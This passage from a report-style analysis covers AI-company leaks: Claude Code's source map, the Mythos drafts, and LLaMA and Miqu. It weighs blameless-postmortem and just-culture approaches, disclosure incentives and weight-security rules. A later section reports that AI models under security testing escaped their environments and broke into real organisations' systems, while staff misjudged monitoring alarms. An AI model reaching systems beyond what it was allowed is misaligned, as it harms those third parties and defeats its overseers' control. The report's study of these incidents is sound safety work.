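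Some of those projects contained no leaked code. A developer named Theo lost a fork in which he had only edited a file of instructions for Claude, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, called this an illegal abuse of the DMCA. The next day Anthropic asked GitHub to reverse about 99% of the removals, restoring everything except the original project and 96 listed forks. Cherny said the extra removals were "not intentional", and his colleague Thariq Shihipar blamed "a communication mistake", according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*.

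Under GitHub's rules, a notice that listed fewer than 100 forks could disable thousands. In *A Better DMCA Process* (2014), GitHub promised not to disable forks automatically unless a notice explicitly included them, but a general claim that "all or most" of them infringe evidently counts. Anthropic (2025) had made the same claim in March 2025, after an earlier leak of Claude Code, and GitHub disabled all 438 projects in the network. GitHub explained in a public note that it did so because the network had more than 100 members and Anthropic had alleged that most of them infringed. Anthropic could have learned from that note that the standard wording can disable an entire network.

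Anthropic had a better copyright claim than Meta had over LLaMA's weights, because courts have long protected source code that people write. The claim is weaker for any parts of Claude Code that Claude wrote, and Anthropic has boasted of automating much of its software development. But as with LLaMA, takedown notices could not remove every copy, and the code was still on GitHub when The Hacker News published its report.

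Criminals used the leak as bait. The security company Zscaler found a GitHub project advertised as the leaked code that instead installed Vidar, which steals data, and GhostSocks, which routes other people's internet traffic through the victim's computer. Trend Micro also found attackers exploiting curiosity about the leak. The victims had gone looking for the code, but they would not have done so without Anthropic's mistake.

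Another apparent attack, aimed at people building the leaked code, was probably a precaution. Claude Code relies on a few internal packages that Anthropic had never put on npm, so anyone who tried to build the program might download whatever a stranger had uploaded under those names. An unknown user soon registered five of the names with empty packages, and a security researcher, Clément Dumas, warned that malicious updates could follow. The Hacker News later added that Anthropic appeared to have reserved the names itself to keep criminals from taking them.

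In an unrelated attack, hackers slipped malware into axios, a popular package that Claude Code depends on, for about three hours on March 31. People who installed or updated Claude Code through npm in those hours may have received it. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Suffers Two Data Exposures in Five Days* reported that Anthropic now recommends its own installer instead of npm.

### A shortcut or a manual step

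Paz, who had helped find the Mythos drafts, told Fortune it looked like the Claude Code leak happened because somebody took a shortcut around the normal safeguards. He said large companies usually check code several times before release, "like a vault requiring several keys to open". Anthropic told Fortune that nobody had bypassed its normal release safeguards.

Cherny wrote on X that a manual deploy step "should have been better automated", as quoted in ITPro's *'There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated'*. In another post, he said the team had not done one of its few manual steps correctly. Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, blamed "process errors", which he linked to the fast pace of Claude Code releases.

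Some people blamed Bun instead. NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* pointed to a known bug that makes Bun produce source maps even when they are turned off. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, replied that the bug affects a tool for developing websites, which Anthropic does not use to build Claude Code. Anthropic owns Bun, so Sumner had an interest in the answer, but his reply is technical enough for other programmers to check. His reply also fits Cherny's account better, since Cherny had no obvious reason to blame his own team for a bug.

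Both of Anthropic's statements can be true, because an engineer can make a mistake in one step of the normal process without bypassing anything. But in that case the process let a 59.8-megabyte file of private code through. Either no later check looked at the contents of the package, or one did and missed the file despite its size.

Paz's explanation would have been less worrying in one respect. If someone had skipped a working check, Anthropic could have just made that check impossible to skip. Anthropic says nobody skipped anything, which would mean it had to add a check or repair one. Paz may have been wrong about the shortcut, but Anthropic's denial supports his other complaint, that a single mistake was enough to expose the source code.

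Smith's point about speed explains only part of this. Lean Blog (2026), which covers how organizations learn from mistakes, argues that "human error" describes what happened but not why, and that investigators should ask why the step was manual. Frequent releases give people more chances to get a manual step wrong, but they are also the usual reason to automate it.

### The same leak in February 2025

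Anthropic had exposed Claude Code's source before. In February 2025, according to Nolan, an early version revealed how the tool worked and how it connected to the company's internal systems. Anthropic removed that version and took down the public code.

The cause was again a source map in the npm package. *Claude Code source code leaked again via npm source map* (CodePawl, 2026) reports that a programmer recovered the code from a text editor's undo history after Anthropic had deleted the package. In March, a second takedown notice from Anthropic (2025) targeted OpenAGI, a program someone had built from the extracted code after removing its login requirement.

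CodePawl also lists a leak by the same route in about September 2025, which would make the March 2026 leak the third. InfoQ mentions a third leak too but attributes the claim to others, while Axios and The Deep Dive count two. The evidence for the September leak is thin, but even two leaks in 13 months raise the question of what Anthropic did after the first.

The corrections that reporters described in 2025 dealt with code that was already public. Deleting a package and sending notices to GitHub may reduce the number of copies, but neither changes how the company prepares its next release. Anthropic may also have changed its release process without announcing it, but if so, the change did not last or did not cover the March 2026 release.

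That could have happened innocently. Claude Code moved to Bun at some point, and an instruction that stopped the old bundler from making source maps would have had no effect on the new one. This is a guess, but it shows the advantage of checking the finished package, since that check still works after the company replaces a tool and loses its settings.

After the 2026 leak, Cherny said the team had made a few improvements to its automation and a couple more were coming. He did not describe them, and InfoQ noted that Anthropic had published no specific remedy beyond withdrawing the affected versions. Outsiders can still check whether the changes work, because anyone can inspect the public npm packages for source maps. A year of packages without source maps would be encouraging but not conclusive, since Anthropic went most or all of a year without a known leak after February 2025.

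### The same mistakes at other companies

Apple made nearly the same mistake with a website. In late 2025 a developer discovered that Apple had released a redesigned App Store site with its debugging files still active, which let anyone with a browser read the site's internal code. In 2018 Apple had published the names of new iPhones, hours before their launch, in a file that lists a website's pages. Nolan cites both cases and adds that Google has left internal documents at public addresses and that other companies' misconfigured servers have exposed data from Tesla vehicles.

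These cases make it hard to argue that Anthropic was unusually careless, since Apple, with more money and a long history of secrecy, also shipped debugging files to the public. The cases also suggest that the problem has little to do with AI, because phone makers and chatbot makers need the same checks on their websites.

AI makes such mistakes easier to find. Nolan points out that coding assistants, including Claude Code, can search public file stores automatically and work out how a company names its files. A forgotten draft might once have stayed hidden for years because nobody thought to look. Companies that relied on this, even unintentionally, now have less time to correct a mistake.

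### Three controls and what each would have caught

npm lets engineers choose a package's contents with either an *allowlist*, which leaves out any file not on it, or a list of files to exclude. If an engineer forgets to update an allowlist, the package may lack a file it needs and fail to run, which people notice at once. Forgetting to update an exclusion list can publish a secret, and this is harder to notice because the package still works.

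An allowlist that named only Claude Code's program file, instructions and license would have kept the source map out. But programmers often list a whole folder to save time, and that would have let the map through, because a bundler normally puts it in the same folder as the program. Gabriel Anhaia, a developer quoted by InfoQ, warned that a mistake in either kind of list can expose everything.

An automated check of the finished package would have covered that possibility. npm has a command that shows what a package will contain without publishing it, and a script can run that command before every release and stop the release if it finds a source map. Bundlers can also put a map inside the program file, where a search for file names would miss it. A better script would compare the package's size with the previous version's and stop the release if it had grown by more than, say, 20%, a limit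 that the extra 59.8 megabytes should have exceeded.

Neither of these would have protected the archive in Anthropic's cloud storage or the Mythos drafts, because they were never part of a package. Private-by-default storage would have protected both. With that default, if someone forgets to make a picture public, readers notice the gap on the page and complain, and someone soon corrects the setting. In Anthropic's CMS, forgetting the setting caused no visible fault, so the mistake could last until an outsider found it.

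Private storage alone would not have kept the source code secret, because the source map in the package contained the full text. Anthropic needed to check the package to prevent that leak, and to keep everything else in private storage. It could also test its storage each night by having a program without a password request every unpublished file and raise an alarm if it received one.

### More automation or another pair of eyes

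Cherny's answer to the leak was to automate more of the release, and a simple calculation supports him. If Larkfield publishes 250 versions of its add-on a year, and the engineer in charge gets the manual step wrong once in 200 times, the chance of at least one bad release in a year is 1 − 0.995²⁵⁰, or about 71%. A script that looks for source maps does the same check on every release.

In theory, a second person could help just as much. If a colleague also checks every package and independently misses one fault in 200, both of them will miss it once in 40,000 releases, and the yearly risk falls below 1%. But the colleague knows that a careful engineer has already looked. If she therefore examines only one package in ten, the yearly risk is still about 68%, even though the approval form makes everyone at Larkfield feel safer.

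Human checks also become harder to sustain as the amount of code grows. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic has reported an eightfold rise in productivity from using AI, measured in lines of code, but warned that this figure almost certainly overstated the gain. Even a much smaller rise would give reviewers more to read.

But a script checks only for what its author thought of. One that rejects source maps would still let through a file of passwords, and no check on Claude Code's packages would have covered the website's store of drafts. A person might wonder why the package had suddenly grown so large, even if nobody had told her to look for source maps. A script can also fail unnoticed, because releases continue and look normal if a change to the build process stops it from running.

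Anthropic also automates the review of its code. Cherny said in June that a team of Claudes catches "pretty much every bug", though Fortune's reporter was skeptical of that phrase. Even perfect review of this kind could have missed the leak in March, because the bundler created the source map after the stage at which reviewers normally read new code. Several copies of one model are also likely to overlook the same things, so their reviews are less independent than those of several people would be.

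Anthropic could have a script check every package and require someone outside the release team to approve any package with a new file or an unusual size. The reviewer would get few requests, each with a specific reason to look. For version 2.1.88, the request would have listed one unexpected file of 59.8 megabytes with a name ending in ".map".

This combination keeps most of the advantage of Cherny's approach and adds the second approval Paz wants. It would slow some releases, perhaps by an hour when the approver is busy. For a company that publishes several times a week, that delay seems minor compared with leaking half a million lines of code.

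### How close these came to serious harm

A privacy setting failed to protect the Mythos drafts because staff had to remember to apply it to each file. Anthropic closed the store as soon as Fortune called, which shows that it had been relying on that setting. The harm was small because the files were mostly old pictures and news that Anthropic was going to announce anyway.

The next exposure might not be so limited. Within two weeks, Anthropic was publishing descriptions of what Mythos could do to other companies' software. If its staff had uploaded a draft detailing an unfixed flaw, the same setting would have exposed it and given attackers a head start. The March exposure was therefore a near miss in how Anthropic stored its drafts, even though it did the public no harm beyond any embarrassment to the people named in the files.

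The manual step in Claude Code's release process failed, which may have caused serious commercial harm. OECD's *Anthropic Faces Security Scrutiny After Claude Code and Mythos AI Leaks* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident database, classes the leak as an incident because it violated Anthropic's intellectual property rights. By that standard, the leak was an accident for the company, not a near miss. The harm is hard to estimate because competitors already had the bundled program and will not announce what else they learned from the leak.

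The public was better protected, partly by design. Anthropic keeps its model weights and customer data on servers, so a packaging mistake in a program that runs on users' computers doesn't publish them to npm. That separation would probably protect them in another leak of the same kind, however capable the model Claude Code uses.

The absence of credentials is harder to judge. Anthropic's engineers may have a rule against putting keys in source code and a tool that enforces it, in which case a second barrier worked, or Anthropic may have been lucky that nobody had left a key there. Anthropic said only that no credentials had escaped, without explaining why. A valid key among the 512,000 lines could have let strangers into whatever system it opened, and Shou's post would have brought them there within hours.

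## How developers investigated and whom they held responsible

Anthropic attributed both of its March 2026 exposures to mistakes by its own staff and announced no punishments. Mistral blamed a customer's employee for the Miqu leak, Meta never identified the person who leaked LLaMA, and OpenAI responded to the Sora protest by suspending every artist in the program. How a developer treats people after a leak affects what it learns about later ones, because people who expect punishment have a reason to hide their mistakes.

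### Just culture and the blameless postmortem

*Just culture* is a policy of treating honest error, risky shortcuts and deliberate violations differently. Employees will report few mistakes if a company punishes every one, but the company must still be able to act against an employee who sells its secrets. The policy's best-known advocate is David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who worked on aviation safety before turning to hospitals. *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), an interview on the US government's patient safety website PSNet, credits his 2001 paper with focusing efforts to reconcile "no blame" with accountability.

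That paper, Marx's *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001), discusses what it calls four evils, which PSNet lists as human error, negligence, reckless conduct and knowing violations. At Larkfield, an engineer who forgets to check a package makes a human error. She is negligent if she never learned what the packaging script includes, when any careful colleague would have. She is reckless if she sees a warning about private files and publishes anyway to meet a deadline. If she posts the files because she thinks the public should have them, she commits a knowing violation.

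Marx later told PSNet that just culture identifies three classes of human fallibility, usually called human error, at-risk behavior and reckless behavior. At-risk behavior is a shortcut that has stopped feeling dangerous, such as driving slightly too fast every day. The usual advice is to console people who make errors, coach people who take shortcuts and punish only the reckless.

James Reason, the psychologist who developed the Swiss cheese model, popularized the *substitution test*. The investigator imagines replacing the person who made the mistake with a competent colleague who has the same information, tools and deadline. If the colleague might well have done the same thing, punishment achieves little, because the next person in the job is likely to repeat the mistake.

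Larkfield's 250 releases a year together carry a 71% chance of at least one bad release. If ten equally careful engineers split those releases evenly, each has only about a 12% chance of causing a bad one that year. Firing an engineer who causes one and hiring someone just as careful would leave next year's risk at 71%.

The test only shows whether someone's conduct was normal, so unsafe conduct can pass it. If every engineer at Larkfield skips the check, for example, each of them passes, and the investigator should ask why managers let the habit spread.

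Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who wrote a book on just culture, objected that these classes are harder to tell apart in practice than their definitions suggest. Whether an act seems like an honest error or a reckless one depends partly on who is judging and how much damage followed. Dekker therefore asked who has the authority to classify an act. After an AI leak, the developer usually does, though it has an interest in the result.

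Many software companies investigate failures by writing a *blameless postmortem*, a review in which they look for causes in the system instead of a culprit. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter by engineers who keep Google's services running, explains that the review records what happened, the damage, the causes and the follow-up work. The reviewers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, but they still describe what people did so that others can learn from it. One engineer whose update took down a critical service for four minutes, until he reversed it, received two bonuses from his peers and applause at a company meeting.

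Google's engineers decide in advance which events require a postmortem. One is a monitoring failure, which usually means that a person found the problem before any alarm did. By that standard, Anthropic would have needed postmortems for the Mythos drafts, the Claude Code source and the Mythos Preview intrusion, because outsiders drew attention to all three.

A blameless postmortem assumes that the people involved had good intentions, while just culture requires someone to check whether they did. The assumption is usually right about a company's own engineers, but wrong about many of the people who leak models.

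### The substitution test applied to four leaks

The Claude Code release is the easiest case to classify. Anthropic's staff said someone got a manual step wrong, which is human error in Marx's sense. The engineer very probably passes the substitution test, because the same kind of file had exposed Claude Code in February 2025, and Apple's web developers had also shipped debugging files to the public.

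Anthropic's managers do less well, because a competent manager who knew about the first leak would probably have added an automatic check. After that leak, in February 2025, the managers could see that a source map might expose the whole program, yet 13 months later the release still depended on a manual step. Anthropic has not described what it did between the two leaks, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone tried to add an automatic check.

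The employee who uploaded Miqu did so deliberately, since nobody publishes a model under an invented name by accident. This was probably a knowing violation, though the employee may have thought that Mistral wouldn't mind. As far as anyone knows, no other early customer leaked the model, so the uploader fails the substitution test. Mensch was still lenient. He called the employee over-enthusiastic and named neither the employee nor the customer. Mistral couldn't discipline another company's employee, but it could have stopped giving that customer early models, and Mensch did not say whether it had.

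Nobody outside Meta can classify the LLaMA leak, because that depends on what the leaker knew and intended. If the leaker was an approved researcher who deliberately broke the terms, they would fail the substitution test, because most approved researchers did not break them. The leak would still have been predictable. If Larkfield sends a model to 5,000 researchers, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The leaker would deserve blame, and so would whoever at Larkfield relied on all 5,000 researchers to keep the model private.

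About 20 of the roughly 300 Sora artists knowingly broke their agreement and signed a letter explaining why. OpenAI suspended all 300. This was a reasonable way to stop the leak before finding its source, though as punishment it would have been unjust to the 280 or so artists who had kept to the terms.

Just culture matters more in the steps after the pause. Once OpenAI knew which artists were involved, it should have restored access for the others, and its description of the pause as temporary suggests that it intended to. It also had reason to ask why 20 testers protested publicly instead of complaining privately. Stricter terms would only have given them more reason to complain about OpenAI's control over what they could share.

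### Whether outsiders can be treated blamelessly

A developer can promise its own engineers that they won't be fired for an honest report, but it can't promise this to a customer's employee, whose employer may disagree. The developer also has less evidence about outsiders, since it can't read their messages or watch them work.

Aviation offers a partial solution. The FAA's waiver of penalties gives pilots a reason to report their mistakes promptly, even though most of them don't work for the agency. An AI developer could similarly promise testers that they will keep their access if they promptly report an accidental exposure. A Larkfield tester who pasted her token into public code would then have a reason to call within the hour rather than hope nobody had noticed.

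Such a promise would not have prevented the Miqu leak or the Sora protest, which were deliberate. It would work better for hosted access than for weights, because a developer that learns of a leak early can cancel an access token but cannot recall a file. A developer can avoid blaming its own staff while still taking action against an outsider who acted in bad faith. If a thief takes Larkfield's weights through an unpatched flaw, the company can prosecute the thief and still ask, without accusing anyone, why nobody had fixed the flaw.

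In July 2026, Anthropic chose not to blame another company after finding that Claude models had got into real organizations' computers during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that ran the test environment. Citing "a blameless postmortem culture", Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It is easier to avoid blaming a partner that made an honest mistake than a contractor who deliberately used a key without permission. But this approach had a practical benefit, because Irregular worked with Anthropic on the review and had little reason to withhold its records.

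### "Human error" as the start of an inquiry

Anthropic attributed the leak of the Mythos drafts to human error in configuring its content management system. Readers learn from this explanation that nobody broke in, which is useful when the leak is first reported, but it is less useful for preventing another one.

An investigator could keep asking why after that answer. Forgetting a setting exposed the drafts only because files were public by default. Anthropic hasn't explained the default, but the people who set up the store may have been thinking of website pictures, which are supposed to be public. The problem lasted because apparently nobody at the company tried to open unpublished files from outside.

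Each of these answers suggests a different repair. Anthropic could remind staff to use the privacy setting, change the default, review new software's settings before using it, or test the store regularly. "Human error" covers only the first answer and supports the weakest of the four repairs. Google's reviewers check for explanations that stop too early by asking whether a postmortem's root cause is "sufficiently deep".

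An investigator can also go too deep. If they keep asking why, they can trace any leak to competition between AI companies, which the person in charge of a website can't change. A sensible place to stop is the deepest cause that someone at the company can fix.

Blaming "the system" can also become a polite way of holding nobody responsible. People choose default settings and decide which steps to automate, and just culture should apply to them too. A manager who ignores repeated warnings about a release process may be more reckless than the engineer who eventually makes the mistake.

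### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News published on October 9, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI asked to examine a security breach caused by its models. He said OpenAI told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job.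 Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Wang said the reason given was access to an executive's email. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three denied leaking to the press and argued that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the METR work while they did it. They said Wang had opened one sensitive email by accident, because the IT department hadn't removed old access, and had reported it within minutes.

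Under just culture, blame would depend on whether the rules were clear and whether the three knew they were breaking them, and the two sides disagree on both points. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing confidential matters or harming the people involved. It also has a legitimate interest in controlling sensitive information, as the Miqu leak illustrates. But if Wang's account is right, other employees may hesitate to report an accidental click, and the researchers say their former colleagues are already afraid to speak.

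### Six elements of a public investigation

A developer that investigates a leak thoroughly can publish enough for other companies to learn from it. A useful public account has six elements:

1. **Timeline:** when the event began, when the developer noticed it and when it ended.
2. **Scope:** what got out, who could have obtained it, and where the developer looked before concluding that nothing else had.
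3. **Immediate cause:** the act or fault that let it out.
4. **Underlying conditions:** the weaknesses that made the act possible or likely.
5. **Corrective action:** a specific change to stop a recurrence. Deleting a leaked file is containment and doesn't count.
6. **Later verification:** evidence, preferably from someone outside the company, that the developer made the change and that it works.

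The table shows how far developers' statements about the leaks cover these elements. Its last two rows cover Anthropic's July review and OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on a breach at Hugging Face. These are fuller disclosures about a different kind of incident, in which models under test got into other organizations' computers. "Partly" means the developer mentioned the element without giving much detail, and "no" means its known statements don't cover it.

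| Event | Timeline | Scope | Immediate cause | Underlying conditions | Corrective action | Later verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (Meta) | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Miqu (Mistral) | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sora (OpenAI) | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Mythos drafts (Anthropic) | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Claude Code source (Anthropic) | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
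| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Security-test incidents (Anthropic, July 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Planned |
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI, August 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Some of these judgments are debatable. Meta is rated "partly" for underlying conditions only because Zuckerberg later said the company had shared LLaMA with so many researchers. The Sora row is a little harsh on OpenAI, since the artists had already publicly explained the immediate cause.

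The developers most often explained the immediate cause, which helps other companies least. Knowing that a customer's employee was too enthusiastic, for example, is less useful to a rival than knowing the terms on which Mistral had shared the weights, or why its watermark had not deterred the employee.

A developer with a "no" may still have investigated privately. When reviews stay inside the company, as Google's postmortems normally do, outsiders can't tell a thorough review from none at all. Anthropic said in April that it was investigating the Mythos Preview intrusion, but before August it had not published most of what it had found. OpenAI and Meta may likewise have learned things about the Sora and LLaMA leaks that they never published. But other developers can't learn from an unpublished review, and nobody outside the company can check whether its recommendations were good.

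### Two fuller reports

On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The announcement prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records for similar incidents on July 23. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, identified three incidents by July 24, and told Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27. It published its report on July 30. According to the report, the earliest incidents happened in April, so they had gone unnoticed for about three months.

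Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found that it had got into real systems in six of them, about one in 23,500. The total lets readers see how rare the failures were, and few accounts of near misses include one. The true rate would be higher if Anthropic misclassified any other such runs as harmless.

The report also lists precautions that Anthropic and Irregular had not taken: checking every route to the internet before the tests, watching the logs in real time and reviewing the records more thoroughly. Anthropic promised, less specifically, to expand monitoring, improve its investigation tools and examine its vendors more rigorously. It was also discussing an outside review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts.

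In the report, Anthropic listed four differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, most of which made Anthropic look better. The organizations that its models broke into were poorly placed to dispute its account, since the two that it had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises companies on AI, pointed out that in both cases the party that caused the incident also held most of the evidence, and described both companies' accounts as substantially self-reported.

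OpenAI's technical report is longer, at 37 pages by Fortune's count (2026). It explains the cause in technical detail, including the flaws in a shared software service that the models used to get out, and ends with a table of events timed to the minute, starting on April 20.

OpenAI also admits in the report that it missed warnings. In late May, a team inside the company saw a model reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised against stopping the test as unnecessary. The leaders who handled a related outage on July 5 did not understand how significant the earlier activity was. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, about eight weeks after the first sighting. In *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) considered this timeline the interesting part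 of the report.

OpenAI disclosed that the on-call staff misjudged the alarm, but it identified the people who made these decisions only by role, as a blameless postmortem would. The company promised to define which kinds of model behavior staff must escalate and who may stop a test. Responders are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false. This rule is much better than a promise to be more careful, because an auditor could test it by raising an alarm and timing the response.

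OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a separate 91-page analysis. But Fortune reported that OpenAI asked the two groups to look only at July 7 to 13. That week included the attack on Hugging Face but not the warnings in May and June. Their analysis is therefore better evidence of what the models did than of how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings. OpenAI was still examining its own response when it published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the report.

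Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Altman that OpenAI's answers were insufficient and that the company had failed to release the logs he requested. The logs would let outsiders test OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. They might also contain other companies' passwords, so a supervised review would probably be safer than publication.

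These reports show that developers can publish all or nearly all six elements within a few weeks. Comparing Meta and Mistral with these developers is slightly unfair, because both reports concern break-ins at other organizations. The developers had to notify those organizations, which could also have spoken publicly themselves. A company whose own model leaks has fewer victims to answer to. The reports also came out in 2026, when AI companies were under far more scrutiny than in 2023.

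### Reasons for saying little

Security is a good reason for withholding details of a vulnerability, though a weaker one once the developer has fixed it. Before then, a precise description would help attackers find it. OpenAI reported one flaw privately to the software's maker on July 6 and published the technical details in late August. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organizations involved, but explained what had gone wrong.

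Lawsuits are a more lasting concern. Lowenstein Sandler notes that records of who knew what, and when, can affect whether a company is found to have given notice in time and who wins a later case. A frank postmortem gives an opponent that evidence in the company's own words. A lawyer at Larkfield would prefer that the company blame "human error" than admit its managers had known about the problem for a year. Companies sometimes accept this risk, as OpenAI did with its admission about the June alarm, but OpenAI may have expected the facts to come out anyway.

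Competition also discourages disclosure. If Mistral had named the customer whose employee leaked Miqu, it might have lost that customer and frightened others. A detailed account of how Anthropic packages Claude Code might help its rivals a little, though much less than the leaked source code already had. A company that publishes its failures may also look less safe than one that hides them, even if it is more careful.

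But when a developer stays silent about an incident, other developers lose the chance to check for the same weakness. The best evidence for this is OpenAI's announcement of July 21, five weeks before its full report, which led Anthropic to find three incidents that neither Anthropic nor the two organizations it reached had noticed. A short, early statement about how something went wrong can therefore give other developers much of the benefit of a long report.

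Anthropic published the details of the Mythos Preview intrusion about four months after it happened. Vendors that supply people to rate and train models may work for several developers at once, as Mercor does. If another developer's systems had the same flaw, contractors working for that developer could have exploited the flaw throughout those months. Anthropic may have warned other companies privately without outsiders knowing.

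Each developer benefits from the others' reports but bears the harm from publishing its own. Suppose a report would cost Larkfield $1 million in embarrassment and legal fees and save four rivals $500,000 each. The five developers together would be $1 million better off, but Larkfield would lose money, so it has a reason not to publish even though it would like the other four to.

Aviation's confidential reporting system reduced that drawback. The same approach would be harder in AI because only a few companies train the most capable models, so readers could often guess which company had the leak. A neutral body could still publish the weakness without describing the incident, for example by warning every developer to check its packages for source maps. Competitors would have learned almost nothing about Anthropic from such a warning in February 2025.

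## Which security rules and reporting duties cover these events

Governments can require developers to report leaks they would rather keep quiet. California's law, in force since January 2026, would not have required a report on any of the five main episodes, because nobody was hurt. The European Union's code of practice comes closer to covering them. Both also call for large developers to document how they protect their weights, a duty Meta did not have when LLaMA leaked in 2023.

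### How protecting weights became a standard

In July 2023, seven American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would invest in protecting unreleased model weights from intruders and insiders. The promise covered only weights that a company intended to keep private, so it did not conflict with Meta's publication of the Llama 2 weights three days earlier.

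In May 2024, the research organization RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, following an interim version in 2023. The study gave developers a scale for measuring their security, with five levels each meant to stop a stronger attacker. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 should also stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by leading intelligence services, and level 5 their highest-priority operations. According to a summary by the company Irregular, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, the study identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimated which attackers could manage each. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the study, and the company later ran Anthropic's security tests.

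The companies' own commitments became more specific over the next two years. OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that several people had to approve access to the storage holding its research models' weights, and that its research network could send data only to listed destinations. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how fast data could leave the computers that held them. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends a security level from RAND's scale for each dangerous ability a model might reach. Meta's February 2025 framework limits access to its riskiest models to a small group and includes protection against theft as far as practicable.

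California has since made such documents compulsory. Under the state's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), developers that build the largest models and have revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must cover how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

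The LLaMA leak preceded these rules but is not among the stated reasons for them. Anthropic tightened its security because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would help someone make weapons such as biological ones. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports that Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, worried more about future models than about those of 2023. The legislature's findings in SB 53 mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but no leak. The LLaMA leak may have made people more receptive to such rules, but that is a guess.

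### Which measures would have worked

Limits on outgoing data work because a model's weights are far larger than its answers. Suppose the weights of Larkfield's hacking model fill one terabyte. A thief could copy them in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If Larkfield caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabytes a second above what its customers need, the copy takes about 28 hours, during which someone may notice. Two-person approval stops a single dishonest employee from copying the weights. Giving fewer people access leaves fewer who could be careless, bribed or tricked.

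The first two measures would not have stopped anyone from forwarding LLaMA or Miqu. Meta and Mistral sent out the weights on purpose, so the traffic was legitimate and a second approver would have had no reason to object. Sending the weights to fewer people would have reduced the risk.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a more detailed list of measures. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the code, but Meta declined. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and raise an alert if someone copies them to a device the developer doesn't manage. If Mistral had managed its customer's server this way, it might have caught the employee who leaked Miqu. The chapter also recommends, where appropriate, hardware that protects weights even while the model runs, so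 that a customer could use a model without being able to forward it.

None of these measures was designed for a packaging error. Claude Code's source map was 59.8 megabytes, which would have passed through Larkfield's cap in six seconds. The company also intended to release the package that contained it. A second approver might have spotted the file, but the companies promised two-person approval for access to weights, not for software releases.

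RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems, some of which source code can reveal, and lists 44 ways to steal them. These insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an insider can give some of them away in a short conversation. The leaked Claude Code source would count as an algorithmic insight only where it revealed such techniques. RAND published the study less than four months after that leak, but describes it as an extension of its work on weights.

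The contractors who used Mythos Preview didn't copy its weights, so a limit on outgoing data would not have stopped the model's answers, which would have passed as ordinary text. Restricting who could use the model would have been more effective. Under the EU chapter, signatories are to limit interface access to unreleased weights to the people who need it, and to check the list of authorized people at least every six months. It is debatable whether using a model through an API counts as access to its weights. The chapter's background checks cover only people who could read or change the weights, or the systems that control access to them, so a developer could comply without checking the people who rate its models' answers.

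The EU's security measures also stop applying to a model once anyone can download a more capable one. Since open models have trailed closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's index, a closed model could lose this protection within months of its release. The developer would probably keep guarding it for commercial reasons.

### California requires an injury

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Unauthorized access to model weights, or theft of them, counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

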